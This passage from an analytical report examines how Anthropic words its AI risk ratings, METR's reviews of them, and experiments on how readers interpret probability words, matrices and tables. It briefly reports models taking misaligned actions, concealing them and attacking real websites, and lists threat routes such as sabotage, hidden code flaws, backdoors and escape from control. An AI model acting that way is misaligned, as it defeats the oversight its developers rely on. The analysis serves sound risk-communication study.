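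Risk can be low even after a threshold has been crossed, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. A director deciding in August whether to pay for those measures needed to know how likely it was that the company had reached the threshold. The "low" rating did not give that probability, and even a 20 per cent chance would have justified many safeguards.

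The review came 16 weeks after the date the rating covered. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in those 16 weeks as they once did in seven months. The company had also finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. It also saw a significant risk that progress would speed up again.

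### What Anthropic disclosed and what it withheld

Much of the case against the February rating comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. The company would have attracted much less criticism if it had published only the rating. Its system card included the five dissenting first answers and a warning that it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future". It also gave METR the survey questions and told it about the person who never answered. METR objected to the wording, then wrote an updated review in the expectation that Anthropic would correct the count and restore the word "modest".

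Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's first review, but it did not use it and made no redactions. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review had appeared. For the November work, Anthropic's formal power was to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

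Anthropic used that power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same and so increase the risk under review. But Anthropic also has trade secrets to protect, and outsiders cannot tell how far each motive explains a particular cut.

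In May, readers could see the main evidence for a rating and learn that it was weak. The evidence in November was much stronger, but readers could not see what METR had seen. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden material, so even the full version would not have settled the matter.

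thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth the price. He suggests that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then examine the evidence in confidence, without Anthropic having to show it to its competitors.

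## How readers understand "very low", "low" and other words for probability

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited increased uncertainty, although its arguments still supported "very low". Readers could not tell how large the change was, because neither rating came with a number. Experiments on how people understand such words suggest that many readers would misjudge it.

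### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first issued this rating as practice for duties it might later have under its own policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that models in use that summer would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. The company has issued at least three more ratings since:

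| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | "Low" |

None of these ratings comes with a numerical range. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the first rating by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to catastrophe. Readers have to guess what counts as significant.

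In April Anthropic thought that the risk had risen, but it kept the same label and changed only the qualifier. The company had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had also concealed their actions. Anthropic did not think that this behavior made serious harm significantly more likely. The rise in April could have been larger than the one in August, although only the August rise changed the label. Between October and February, Anthropic had dropped the word "fully" from the rating, which might reflect a slightly higher risk or just a different writer.

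Axios reported that Anthropic attributed the new label to recent cybersecurity incidents. The company had assessed the same eight routes to catastrophe as in February, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code, escape from the company's control and interference in government decisions.

Anthropic's misalignment risk rating also counts only harm that a model causes on purpose, and leaves out mistakes such as careless code. thezvi considers this a serious gap because he thinks most of the damage from OpenAI's runaway agents in July was a by-product of other aims. Someone who read that "misalignment risk is low" would probably assume that the rating covered such damage.

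### How Anthropic combined the words

Anthropic defines the risk in its August report as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour with the company's precautions in place. "Low" therefore describes a probability multiplied by an amount of harm.

Anthropic divides the main part of this risk into three types of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, Anthropic multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that the company's precautions would fail to stop.

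Anthropic gives these quantities in words. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and says it is "likely" to mitigate that harm. It uses the same two words for context-dependent misalignment. It calls severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm.

Two careful readers could put very different numbers on these words. In the table, one catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm:

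| Type of misalignment | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 unit × 10% not stopped = 0.1 | 5 units × 34% not stopped = 1.7 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 1 unit × 10% not stopped = 0.1 | 5 units × 34% not stopped = 1.7 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% chance × 100 units × 25% not stopped = 0.25 | 10% chance × 100 units × 45% not stopped = 4.5 |
| Total | 0.45 | 7.9 |

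The pessimistic total is about 18 times the optimistic one. If a further safeguard cost 5 units and removed the whole risk, the optimistic reader would go without it and the pessimistic reader would buy it. Both readings are plausible, because they fit the definitions used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. It defines "very unlikely" as at most 10 per cent and "likely" as at least 66 per cent.

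The table assumes that pervasive misalignment would cause a full catastrophe unless the company stopped it. If it did so only one time in ten, the totals would fall to about 0.2 and 3.9 but would still differ by a factor of 17.

Anthropic arrives at the phrase "very unlikely" by combining four arguments that each support a weaker one. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of current ones both suggest that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that its actual training produced such misalignment.

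Suppose that each argument alone would reduce a 50 per cent chance to 20 per cent where Anthropic writes "unlikely", and to 30 per cent where it writes "somewhat unlikely". If the four arguments are independent, together they reduce it to about 1 per cent, which fits "very unlikely". But the arguments depend partly on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour when it happens. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, all four could fail together, and the chance might be nearer 20 per cent. Anthropic judges such covert abilities "unlikely", again without giving a number.

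thezvi noticed a simpler problem with the sum. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone plants in a model, as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" is a higher band than "very low", the overall rating had to be at least "low" whether or not the company's uncertainty had grown.

### METR's review and other objections

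METR published a review of the misalignment rating on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. thezvi writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the company's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

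Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after receiving the company's comments. The limited evidence was a more important constraint. In October METR was mainly checking an argument, whereas for its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) could use its own measurement of the model's abilities, preliminary results from unreleased tests and non-public material from Anthropic. METR's agreement in October therefore adds less to what outsiders know about the models themselves. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

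thezvi's sharpest objection concerns the claim that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, the company has by definition failed to detect it, and a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it has not detected. Anthropic could reply that general precautions, such as limits on what a model can reach, also work against problems nobody has identified. thezvi concedes that "somewhat likely" is a weak claim.

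He also rejects Anthropic's claim that its list of eight routes is sufficient. The company wrote the list and then explained how it had dealt with each item, which gives little evidence about routes nobody thought of. He thinks the list would be better evidence if Anthropic had designed its defences first and then tested them against the eight routes.

Much of the rest of Anthropic's case is that a model would have to misbehave repeatedly to cause a catastrophe, and that the company's monitoring would catch it at least once. thezvi points to the models' attacks on real websites, which the company was slow to notice. This is a fair reason to doubt the monitoring, although Anthropic did find the attacks once it looked.

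Despite all this, thezvi, one of the report's most persistent critics, accepts the rating of "low", as do Anthropic and METR, though the three disagree about the reasoning behind it. They may hold similar views of the risk, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in thirty could both call it low.

Readers further from the evidence had more trouble. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) correctly reported the move from "very low" to "low", but said the rating covered "smaller hazards" than catastrophic harm, when catastrophic harm was what Anthropic was rating. The article also treated the rating as a "chance", and named the cybersecurity incidents as the cause of the change without mentioning that Anthropic's arguments still supported "very low".

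### Experiments on words for probability

American intelligence analysts warned in a 1951 estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent of the CIA, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

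Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, and none of them had noticed the disagreement when they approved the sentence. In a 1964 essay, Kent described how he had tried to fix the meaning of such terms, with "probable" at about 75 per cent and "almost certainly not" at about 7 per cent. Some colleagues, whom he nicknamed the poets, resisted because they thought numbers implied a precision that analysts did not have.

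The IPCC defined its probability terms numerically, so psychologists could test whether readers understood them as defined. In the first of a series of experiments, published in 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had meant. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw sentences with the numbers added next to the words.

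The volunteers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They read "very likely" as much less than the official minimum of 90 per cent, and "very unlikely" as much more than the official maximum of 10. Even those who had the table often gave figures outside the official ranges. Printing the numbers within the sentence brought estimates closer to what the IPCC meant, although many still didn't match it. Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages.

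A developer would therefore help readers more by printing the probability range each time it uses "very low" than by defining the term only in an appendix.

Studies of medicines show the largest errors, and they cover the small probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. European regulators assign a frequency to each term that drug companies use for side effects. Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor asked members of the public in 2002 what the terms meant:

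| Term | Official frequency | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | More than 10% | 65% |
| Common | 1 to 10% | 45% |
| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 8% |
| Very rare | Less than 0.01% | 4% |

For "very rare", the average estimate was at least 400 times too high. The average exaggerates the typical reader's mistake, because a few very high answers raise it a lot and no answer can be below zero to offset them. The same effect may partly explain why estimates in the IPCC experiments shifted towards the middle. Even so, patients who guess very high may stop taking a medicine they need.

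Knapp, Raynor and Berry followed this up in 2004 with a randomised trial of 120 heart patients who were taking statins. Each patient read about one side effect, with its likelihood given either in words or as a percentage. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its likelihood at 34 per cent on average, while those who read the true figure of 2.5 per cent put it at 8 per cent. For pancreatitis, the average estimate was 18 per cent among patients who read "rare" and 2 per cent among those who read the true figure of 0.04 per cent. Patients given percentages made much smaller errors, but their estimate for pancreatitis was still about fifty times too high. European medicine leaflets now print a frequency beside the word, such as "may affect up to 1 in 10 people" for a common side effect.

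Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when it described a more severe outcome. If this applies to AI risk ratings, readers would assign a higher probability to a "low" risk of mass death than to a "low" risk of a service outage, even if the company meant the same probability by both.

Two phrases with similar probabilities can also lead to opposite decisions. In a 1999 experiment by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, about nine in ten people recommended a migraine treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when they read that its effect was "quite uncertain". People put both phrases at roughly 30 per cent, but the first draws attention to the chance of success and the second to the chance of failure. "Very low" and "not negligible" differ in the same way, so a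 journalist who quotes only half of an early Anthropic rating can change the impression it gives.

None of these experiments tested "very low" as a rating of AI risk, but they suggest that the public would overestimate the probability if Anthropic meant about one in a million. If Anthropic meant 3 per cent, many directors might underestimate it, since in most businesses nobody needs to discuss a "very low" risk. Without a number from Anthropic, nobody can tell whether its readers are overestimating or underestimating the probability.

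### Likelihood and confidence as separate statements

The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies both state likelihood and confidence separately. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and an analyst might give the same chance to a coup in a country he knows little about. One good report from the capital could move the analyst's estimate to 10 or 90 per cent, but learning more about an ordinary coin would not change the estimate for the coin.

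Under guidance that the IPCC adopted in 2010, its authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they add a likelihood term from a separate list. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which took its present form in 2015, sets the rules for American intelligence analysts. It assigns each likelihood term a range of probabilities, and forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them.

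The two lists assign different ranges to the same words:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% | 20 to 45% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% | 80 to 95% |

A former intelligence officer who read that Claude models were "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities might take this to mean a 30 per cent chance, while a climate scientist might take it to mean 5 per cent. Both figures would fit the definition of "unlikely" used in the reader's own profession.

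Anthropic could have written its August rating this way: "We think catastrophic harm from misalignment is very unlikely. We are less confident in this judgement than we were in February because of recent incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations." If it had also given a probability range after "very unlikely", readers would have known both what the company believed and what had changed.

A trustee who saw only the word "low" could not tell whether the risk had risen or the evidence had become weaker. The trustee may want stronger safeguards if the risk has risen, but may first want better evidence, such as a fuller outside review, if the evidence has become weaker.

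However, there is a good defence of what Anthropic did. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the argument is wrong. The overall probability of disaster is the risk if the argument holds times the chance that it holds, plus the risk if it fails times the chance that it fails.

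Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 5 per cent if they are not. If confidence that the arguments are sound falls from 95 to 80 per cent, the overall risk rises from about 0.35 per cent (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5) to about 1.1 per cent, even though the risk if the arguments are sound is still 0.1 per cent. Lower confidence can therefore be a good reason to raise a risk rating, and a director who must act immediately should use the overall figure.

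But this defence works only if the company reports the figures behind its rating, because readers cannot recover them from the word "low". In the example, a reader who had the 0.1 per cent, the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent could see that most of the risk came from possible flaws in the arguments. A reader who trusted the arguments less could also recalculate the risk, which would be about 2.6 per cent with 50 per cent trust.

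### Are numbers for unprecedented events invented?

Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so critics of numerical estimates object that any percentage would be made up and that readers would trust it too much. Someone might also multiply several such guesses and present the result as a measurement. Companies have a self-interested reason to prefer words as well, since "2 per cent chance of catastrophe" would bring worse publicity than "low".

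The worry that numerical estimates carry undeserved authority is justified. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The managers' figure had little evidence behind it and made the shuttle look far safer than it was.

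Yet Feynman could challenge the managers' estimate because they had given a number. He pointed out that, if it were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to the rate the engineers had estimated. If the managers and engineers had both called the risk "low", Feynman would have had a harder time showing that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

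Rating a risk in words also requires a guess about its size. Anthropic's staff needed some idea of how large the risk was to have a basis for choosing "low" instead of "very low", and readers get only part of that idea from the label.

Forecasting research gives some reason to think that the lost detail is worth having. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts of political events from a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. Many of the questions concerned events without close precedents. Rounding the numerical forecasts to a few broad categories, like those that intelligence analysts use, made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

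That result supports using numbers for questions that people can settle within months. It does not show that anyone can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, since such events are too rare to test the forecasts. Some of the quantities in Anthropic's argument are easier to check. For example, the company can measure how often its staff catch harmful behaviour that colleagues have planted as a test, and replace "likely to be mitigated" with the measured rate and an interval. The chance that a model has a kind of misalignment nobody has seen would remain a judgement.

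A developer can still give a range for such judgements. If Anthropic's experts could say only that the risk was between 0.1 and 5 per cent, a trustee whose break-even probability was 1 per cent would know that the decision depended on evidence the company did not yet have.

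## Tables, charts and labels: which displays help non-experts judge risk

A report can give a director a range such as "0.1 to 5 per cent" in a sentence, a table or a chart. Researchers have compared such displays in experiments that randomly assigned people to see different versions. None of these experiments used AI safety results. Most asked members of the public about medicines, floods or official statistics, where the evidence is stronger and less disputed than it is for an AI catastrophe.

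### The British risk matrix

The British government's National Risk Register plots possible emergencies on a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The 2017 edition numbered the levels 1 to 5, although each level of likelihood is five times as high as the one below. A risk at level 4 has a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening, and one at level 2 has a 0.2 to 1 per cent chance. The first risk is about 25 times as likely as the second, but a reader could take the numbers to mean that it is only twice as likely.

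*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested this design with 2,699 British adults. Participants saw imaginary flood risks and answered questions such as which of two risks a new measure had reduced more. To answer correctly, they had to remember that the steps grow larger towards the top of the scale.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew with the level of risk, or a paragraph of text. All four groups averaged between 7 and 8 correct answers out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, by about half a question. Participants could read the displays well enough to get more than 6 of 8 simple questions right, such as how likely a given risk was, but they had trouble comparing risks.

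In the second experiment, some of the 1,273 participants saw levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. All of them had read that each level was five times the one before. The table gives average scores out of 18:

| Numbering and place of the key | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5, key built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
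| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625, key built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The new numbering raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The numbering still helped when the researchers left out questions that people could answer just by reading the axis. Whether people saw a picture or text mattered much less. With the new numbering and a separate key, text did about as well as the best matrix. According to the Winton Centre, the 2020 edition of the register used the growing cells, which had helped far less than the numbering.

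An AI developer could apply this result by printing the size of each step on its scale. Anthropic, for example, could say whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or ten times. Expert readers need this help too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56 per cent correctly read graphs with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value, compared with 93 per cent for ordinary graphs. In Sutherland and colleagues' own study, participants who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard matrix, so a board that uses matrices regularly might gain less from one with a new shape.

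### Colours and the pull of a boundary

Most organizations colour their risk matrices. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), in *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?*, found preliminary evidence that people prefer options that move a risk across a colour boundary, even when another option would reduce the risk more.

Suppose two measures cost the same and address equally severe harms. The first cuts the probability of one harm from 20 to 10 per cent but leaves its risk rating yellow. The second cuts the probability of another from 6 to 4 per cent and turns its rating green. The first measure prevents five times as much expected harm, but someone guided by the change of colour would choose the second.

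The effect did not appear consistently across levels of impact, so it needs replication. If it is real, it matters for boards, because highly numerate people were the most likely to show it. A director might pay to move an AI model from "Medium" to "Low" and neglect a larger reduction within "High". The researchers suggest leaving colours out when the aim is to inform. Shading can also mislead. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) reports evidence that people take darker areas on hazard maps to be more dangerous.

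### The Homeland Security colours

From March 2002 to April 2011, the US Homeland Security Advisory System rated the terrorist threat on a scale of five colours: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials chose a level by considering how credible, well corroborated, specific and imminent a threat was, and how grave its consequences would be. The colour therefore combined likelihood, severity and the quality of the evidence, and when it changed, the public could not tell which of these had changed.

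Each colour came with protective measures for federal agencies to take, but the public got much less guidance. During an orange alert, officials asked people to be vigilant, often without saying where or how an attack might happen.

The national level stayed at yellow for most of nine years, so people could usually have guessed it without checking. It rose to orange five times, for about three months in total, and never fell to green or blue. After the last orange period ended in January 2004, changes applied only to particular places or industries. Officials used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot against airliners.

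In 2009 a task force appointed by the Department of Homeland Security found that the public was at best indifferent to the colour-coded alert system and at worst had little confidence in it. In 2011 the department replaced the colours with written alerts that still rated the threat as "elevated" or "imminent", but also described it, recommended precautions and had an expiry date.

This history is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody ran a system without colours for comparison, and people may have lost confidence for political reasons. But the subject is closer to AI risk than medicines are, because officials were rating a rare and disputed threat from evidence they could not fully publish.

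### Tables of benefits and harms

A drug facts box is a one-page table that shows how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a medicine. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed it because American drug advertisements contained long lists of side effects but seldom any information about how well the drug worked.

With Gilbert Welch, they published two randomized trials in 2009. In one, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either the usual small print or facts boxes. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68 per cent of the facts-box group chose the more effective one, compared with 31 per cent of the others. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review Woloshin co-wrote, gives a recent example. The box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows no meaningful benefit over a placebo in the two main trials combined, next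 to figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

The 2009 trial changed both the layout and the information, because the small print lacked the key numbers. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) changed only the layout. They gave 2,305 British adults the same facts about flu vaccines or antibiotics for ear infections, in either a table or paragraphs. Participants then answered 12 questions, such as how many children in 100 had a ruptured eardrum after taking antibiotics.

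The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, about 65 per cent of the people who saw the table did better than the average reader of the text. The gain was similar across levels of education and numeracy. Six weeks later, the table group remembered only slightly more (0.12 standard deviations). The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the information, how well informed they felt or which treatment they would recommend.

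The two results are compatible because the studies offered different kinds of choice. In the 2009 study, one drug was clearly better, and most people without the box could not tell. Brick and colleagues chose treatments without a clear best option, so better understanding would not necessarily move people towards either choice. Their trial is also better evidence of the layout's effect. They registered their plan in advance, whereas the earlier experiments mostly used convenience samples and all favoured the box, which suggests that some unfavourable results went unpublished. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information made no clear recommendation on fact boxes because it could include only two small trials of them.

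For an AI developer, publishing the numbers is probably more useful than any improvement in their layout. The column for people who did not take the drug also helps, because it lets patients see how many of the reported headaches would have happened anyway. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* describes a randomized survey that compared how well standard leaflets and alternatives, including facts boxes, convey this. The equivalent for AI is to show how often novices complete a task with and without a model, as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues did.

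Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, uses a related display for professional readers: a summary-of-findings table at the front of its reviews. Each row gives one outcome, its frequency with and without the treatment, the number of participants and a rating of the evidence. In 2010 Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman gave 33 people at a Cochrane meeting a review with or without the table. On one question about the results, 93 per cent of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44 per cent of those without it. On a second question, the figures were 87 and 11 per cent. People with the table found the key information in about 90 seconds, compared with four minutes for the others.

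The sample was very small, and the participants knew medical reviews well. But their task was similar to a trustee's search through a 186-page risk report, because everyone had the full document and the table only made the answer easier to find.

### Plain counts and icon charts

A plain count such as "5 in 100" expresses a probability as a number of cases. An icon chart shows the same count as a picture, for example 100 figures with five coloured in.

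The way a developer writes a probability can change readers' decisions. Pighin et al. (2023) offered people a choice between a certain loss and a gamble. Fewer people took the gamble when its chance of loss was written in the form "1 in 20" than in a form such as "5 in 100". The effect disappeared in one study where the gamble was better than the certain loss by a wider margin. The "1 in" form also makes risks harder to compare, because a larger second number means a smaller risk. Sutherland and colleagues stopped using it after their first experiment and wrote every likelihood as a number out of 500. A developer that reports several probabilities should use the same denominator for all.

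The evidence for icon charts is mixed. Brick and colleagues describe one study in which adding icon charts to fact boxes did not affect comprehension, and another in which people understood a table and a flow diagram better than an icon chart, a bar chart or a risk scale.

Charts can also change how much people will pay. Stone et al. (2003) describe an experiment with two toothpastes, one of which cut the number of people with gum disease from 30 to 15 in 5,000. Participants offered more for the safer toothpaste when they saw the patients as stick figures instead of numbers. Asterisks and bar charts had a similar effect. The pictures drew far more attention to the people who fell ill than to the thousands who did not.

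Counts work well for AI test results, such as 7 hacking challenges solved out of 13, because the tests really happened and a reader can see how few there were. They work less well for catastrophes, because a picture of 1,000 worlds with one destroyed might make the risk more vivid without giving the reader better evidence about it.

Asking directors which display they like best is a poor way to choose one. *The Lure of Beauty* (Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero, 2023) gave 160 people information about painkillers and found that most of their choices between displays depended on attractiveness rather than comprehension. In the matrix experiment, too, more people preferred the 1-to-5 numbering (42 per cent) than the numbering that helped them (35 per cent).

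### Ranges and trust

Developers might fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers distrust them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

In the first experiment, participants read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence that admitted "some uncertainty" and added that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They gave ratings from 1 to 7:

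| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With the verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The same pattern held for immigration figures, a subject that divides the British public. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw only "3.9%".

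The verbal statement set no limits on the possible error, so this was not purely a comparison of words with numbers. Someone who learns only that a figure might be wrong has reason to trust it less than someone who learns how wrong it might be. One of Anthropic's February ratings, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", also sets no limits on the possible error.

Readers did not notice uncertainty when the only sign of it was a word such as "estimated" or "around". In one experiment, a range with a central estimate kept readers' trust, but a range alone or an estimate with "±" lowered it. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of a range, people judged the number about equally uncertain. A director might therefore react in much the same way to "1 to 2 per cent" and "0.1 to 10 per cent", unless the developer explains which decisions the wider range leaves open.

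The findings apply best to claims about what a model can do now, since this is a present fact that better measurement could settle, like the number of unemployed people. People may respond differently to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after reading a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. The BBC's readers also rated the statisticians as highly trustworthy to begin with, and people may place less trust in an AI company judging its own product.

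### Labels for the quality of evidence

A range cannot show every weakness in the evidence, such as a badly designed test, so medical reviewers also label the quality of the evidence. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested such labels in two trials with 2,140 American adults. Participants saw a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16 to 5.5 per cent.

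In the second trial, the graphic labelled the evidence as high quality, labelled it as low quality or did not mention quality. Trust in the information averaged 4.68 out of 7 with the "high" label, 4.07 with the "low" label and 4.48 with no label. The difference between "high" and no label was small enough to be due to chance, but trust was clearly lower with the "low" label than in either other group. People who saw no label therefore responded much as if the evidence were high quality. They may have assumed that it was, or people may react more strongly to bad news about evidence than to good news.

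Leaving out the label for evidence quality favours developers with weak evidence. Anthropic's August rating for misalignment had no such label, so readers probably assumed the evidence was better than the company thought.

But a quality label can also change how people read the number beside it. Participants who saw the evidence labelled "low" quality thought eye protection was less effective, although the percentages were the same. In the first trial they were also less likely to say they would wear it, but this effect did not appear in the second trial. If a developer wrote "10 per cent chance of a dangerous capability, low-quality evidence", some readers might conclude that the danger was smaller, although weak evidence means it could also be larger. Printing a range such as "2 to 40 per cent" next to the label would make that mistake less likely.

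### When trust and decisions disagree

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a whole message. One argued for a course of action, as official messages often do. The other gave benefits and risks, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

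For COVID-19 vaccines, the 1,959 participants trusted the balanced and persuasive versions about equally. For a proposed British nuclear power station, 1,034 participants trusted the balanced version more (4.92 versus 4.70 out of 7) and also thought better of its writers. People who already doubted nuclear power accounted for most of the difference. Yet the persuasive version left its readers more supportive of the power station.

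The nuclear study is the closest of these experiments to the decisions officials make about AI, because participants judged a public policy about a contested technology. It suggests that a developer could win more support for a release with a one-sided report than with a balanced one, so winning approval is not evidence that a report has informed its readers. Because the researchers changed several features of the message at once, the effect of each is unknown.

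### Ranking the displays

The displays come out in a different order depending on the measure. This table puts comprehension first, because a director who misunderstands a probability cannot compare it with a break-even point:

| Display | Comprehension | Trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Table of outcomes with and without the product | Better than the same facts in text | No difference from text | Better when one option was clearly superior; otherwise unchanged |
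| 2. Central estimate with a range | Readers notice the uncertainty but hardly its width | Almost unchanged | Not tested |
| 3. Label for evidence quality | Corrects the assumption that the evidence is good | Lower when the label is "low" | Changed intentions in one of two trials |
| 4. Matrix that prints the size of its steps | About 3 more correct answers in 18 than with levels 1 to 5 | Not tested | No effect on whether people chose to reduce likelihood or impact |
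| 5. Icon chart | Little or no gain over numbers | No difference in the one trial | Can make people pay more to avoid a risk |
| 6. Verbal statement of uncertainty | Readers notice it but learn no limits | Lowest of the formats for uncertainty | Not tested |
| 7. Colour scale | No gain shown | Public confidence was low in the American case | May favour crossing a boundary over reducing risk |

If displays were ranked by trust alone, a single number with no range or quality label would often come first. The extra trust would come from hiding weaknesses, which is a reason not to rank by trust. The first three displays work well together because each supplies something the others lack. No trial has shown that their benefits add up, though, and a crowded page could undo some of them. In the matrix experiment, building the key into the text made the sentences longer and lowered the score.

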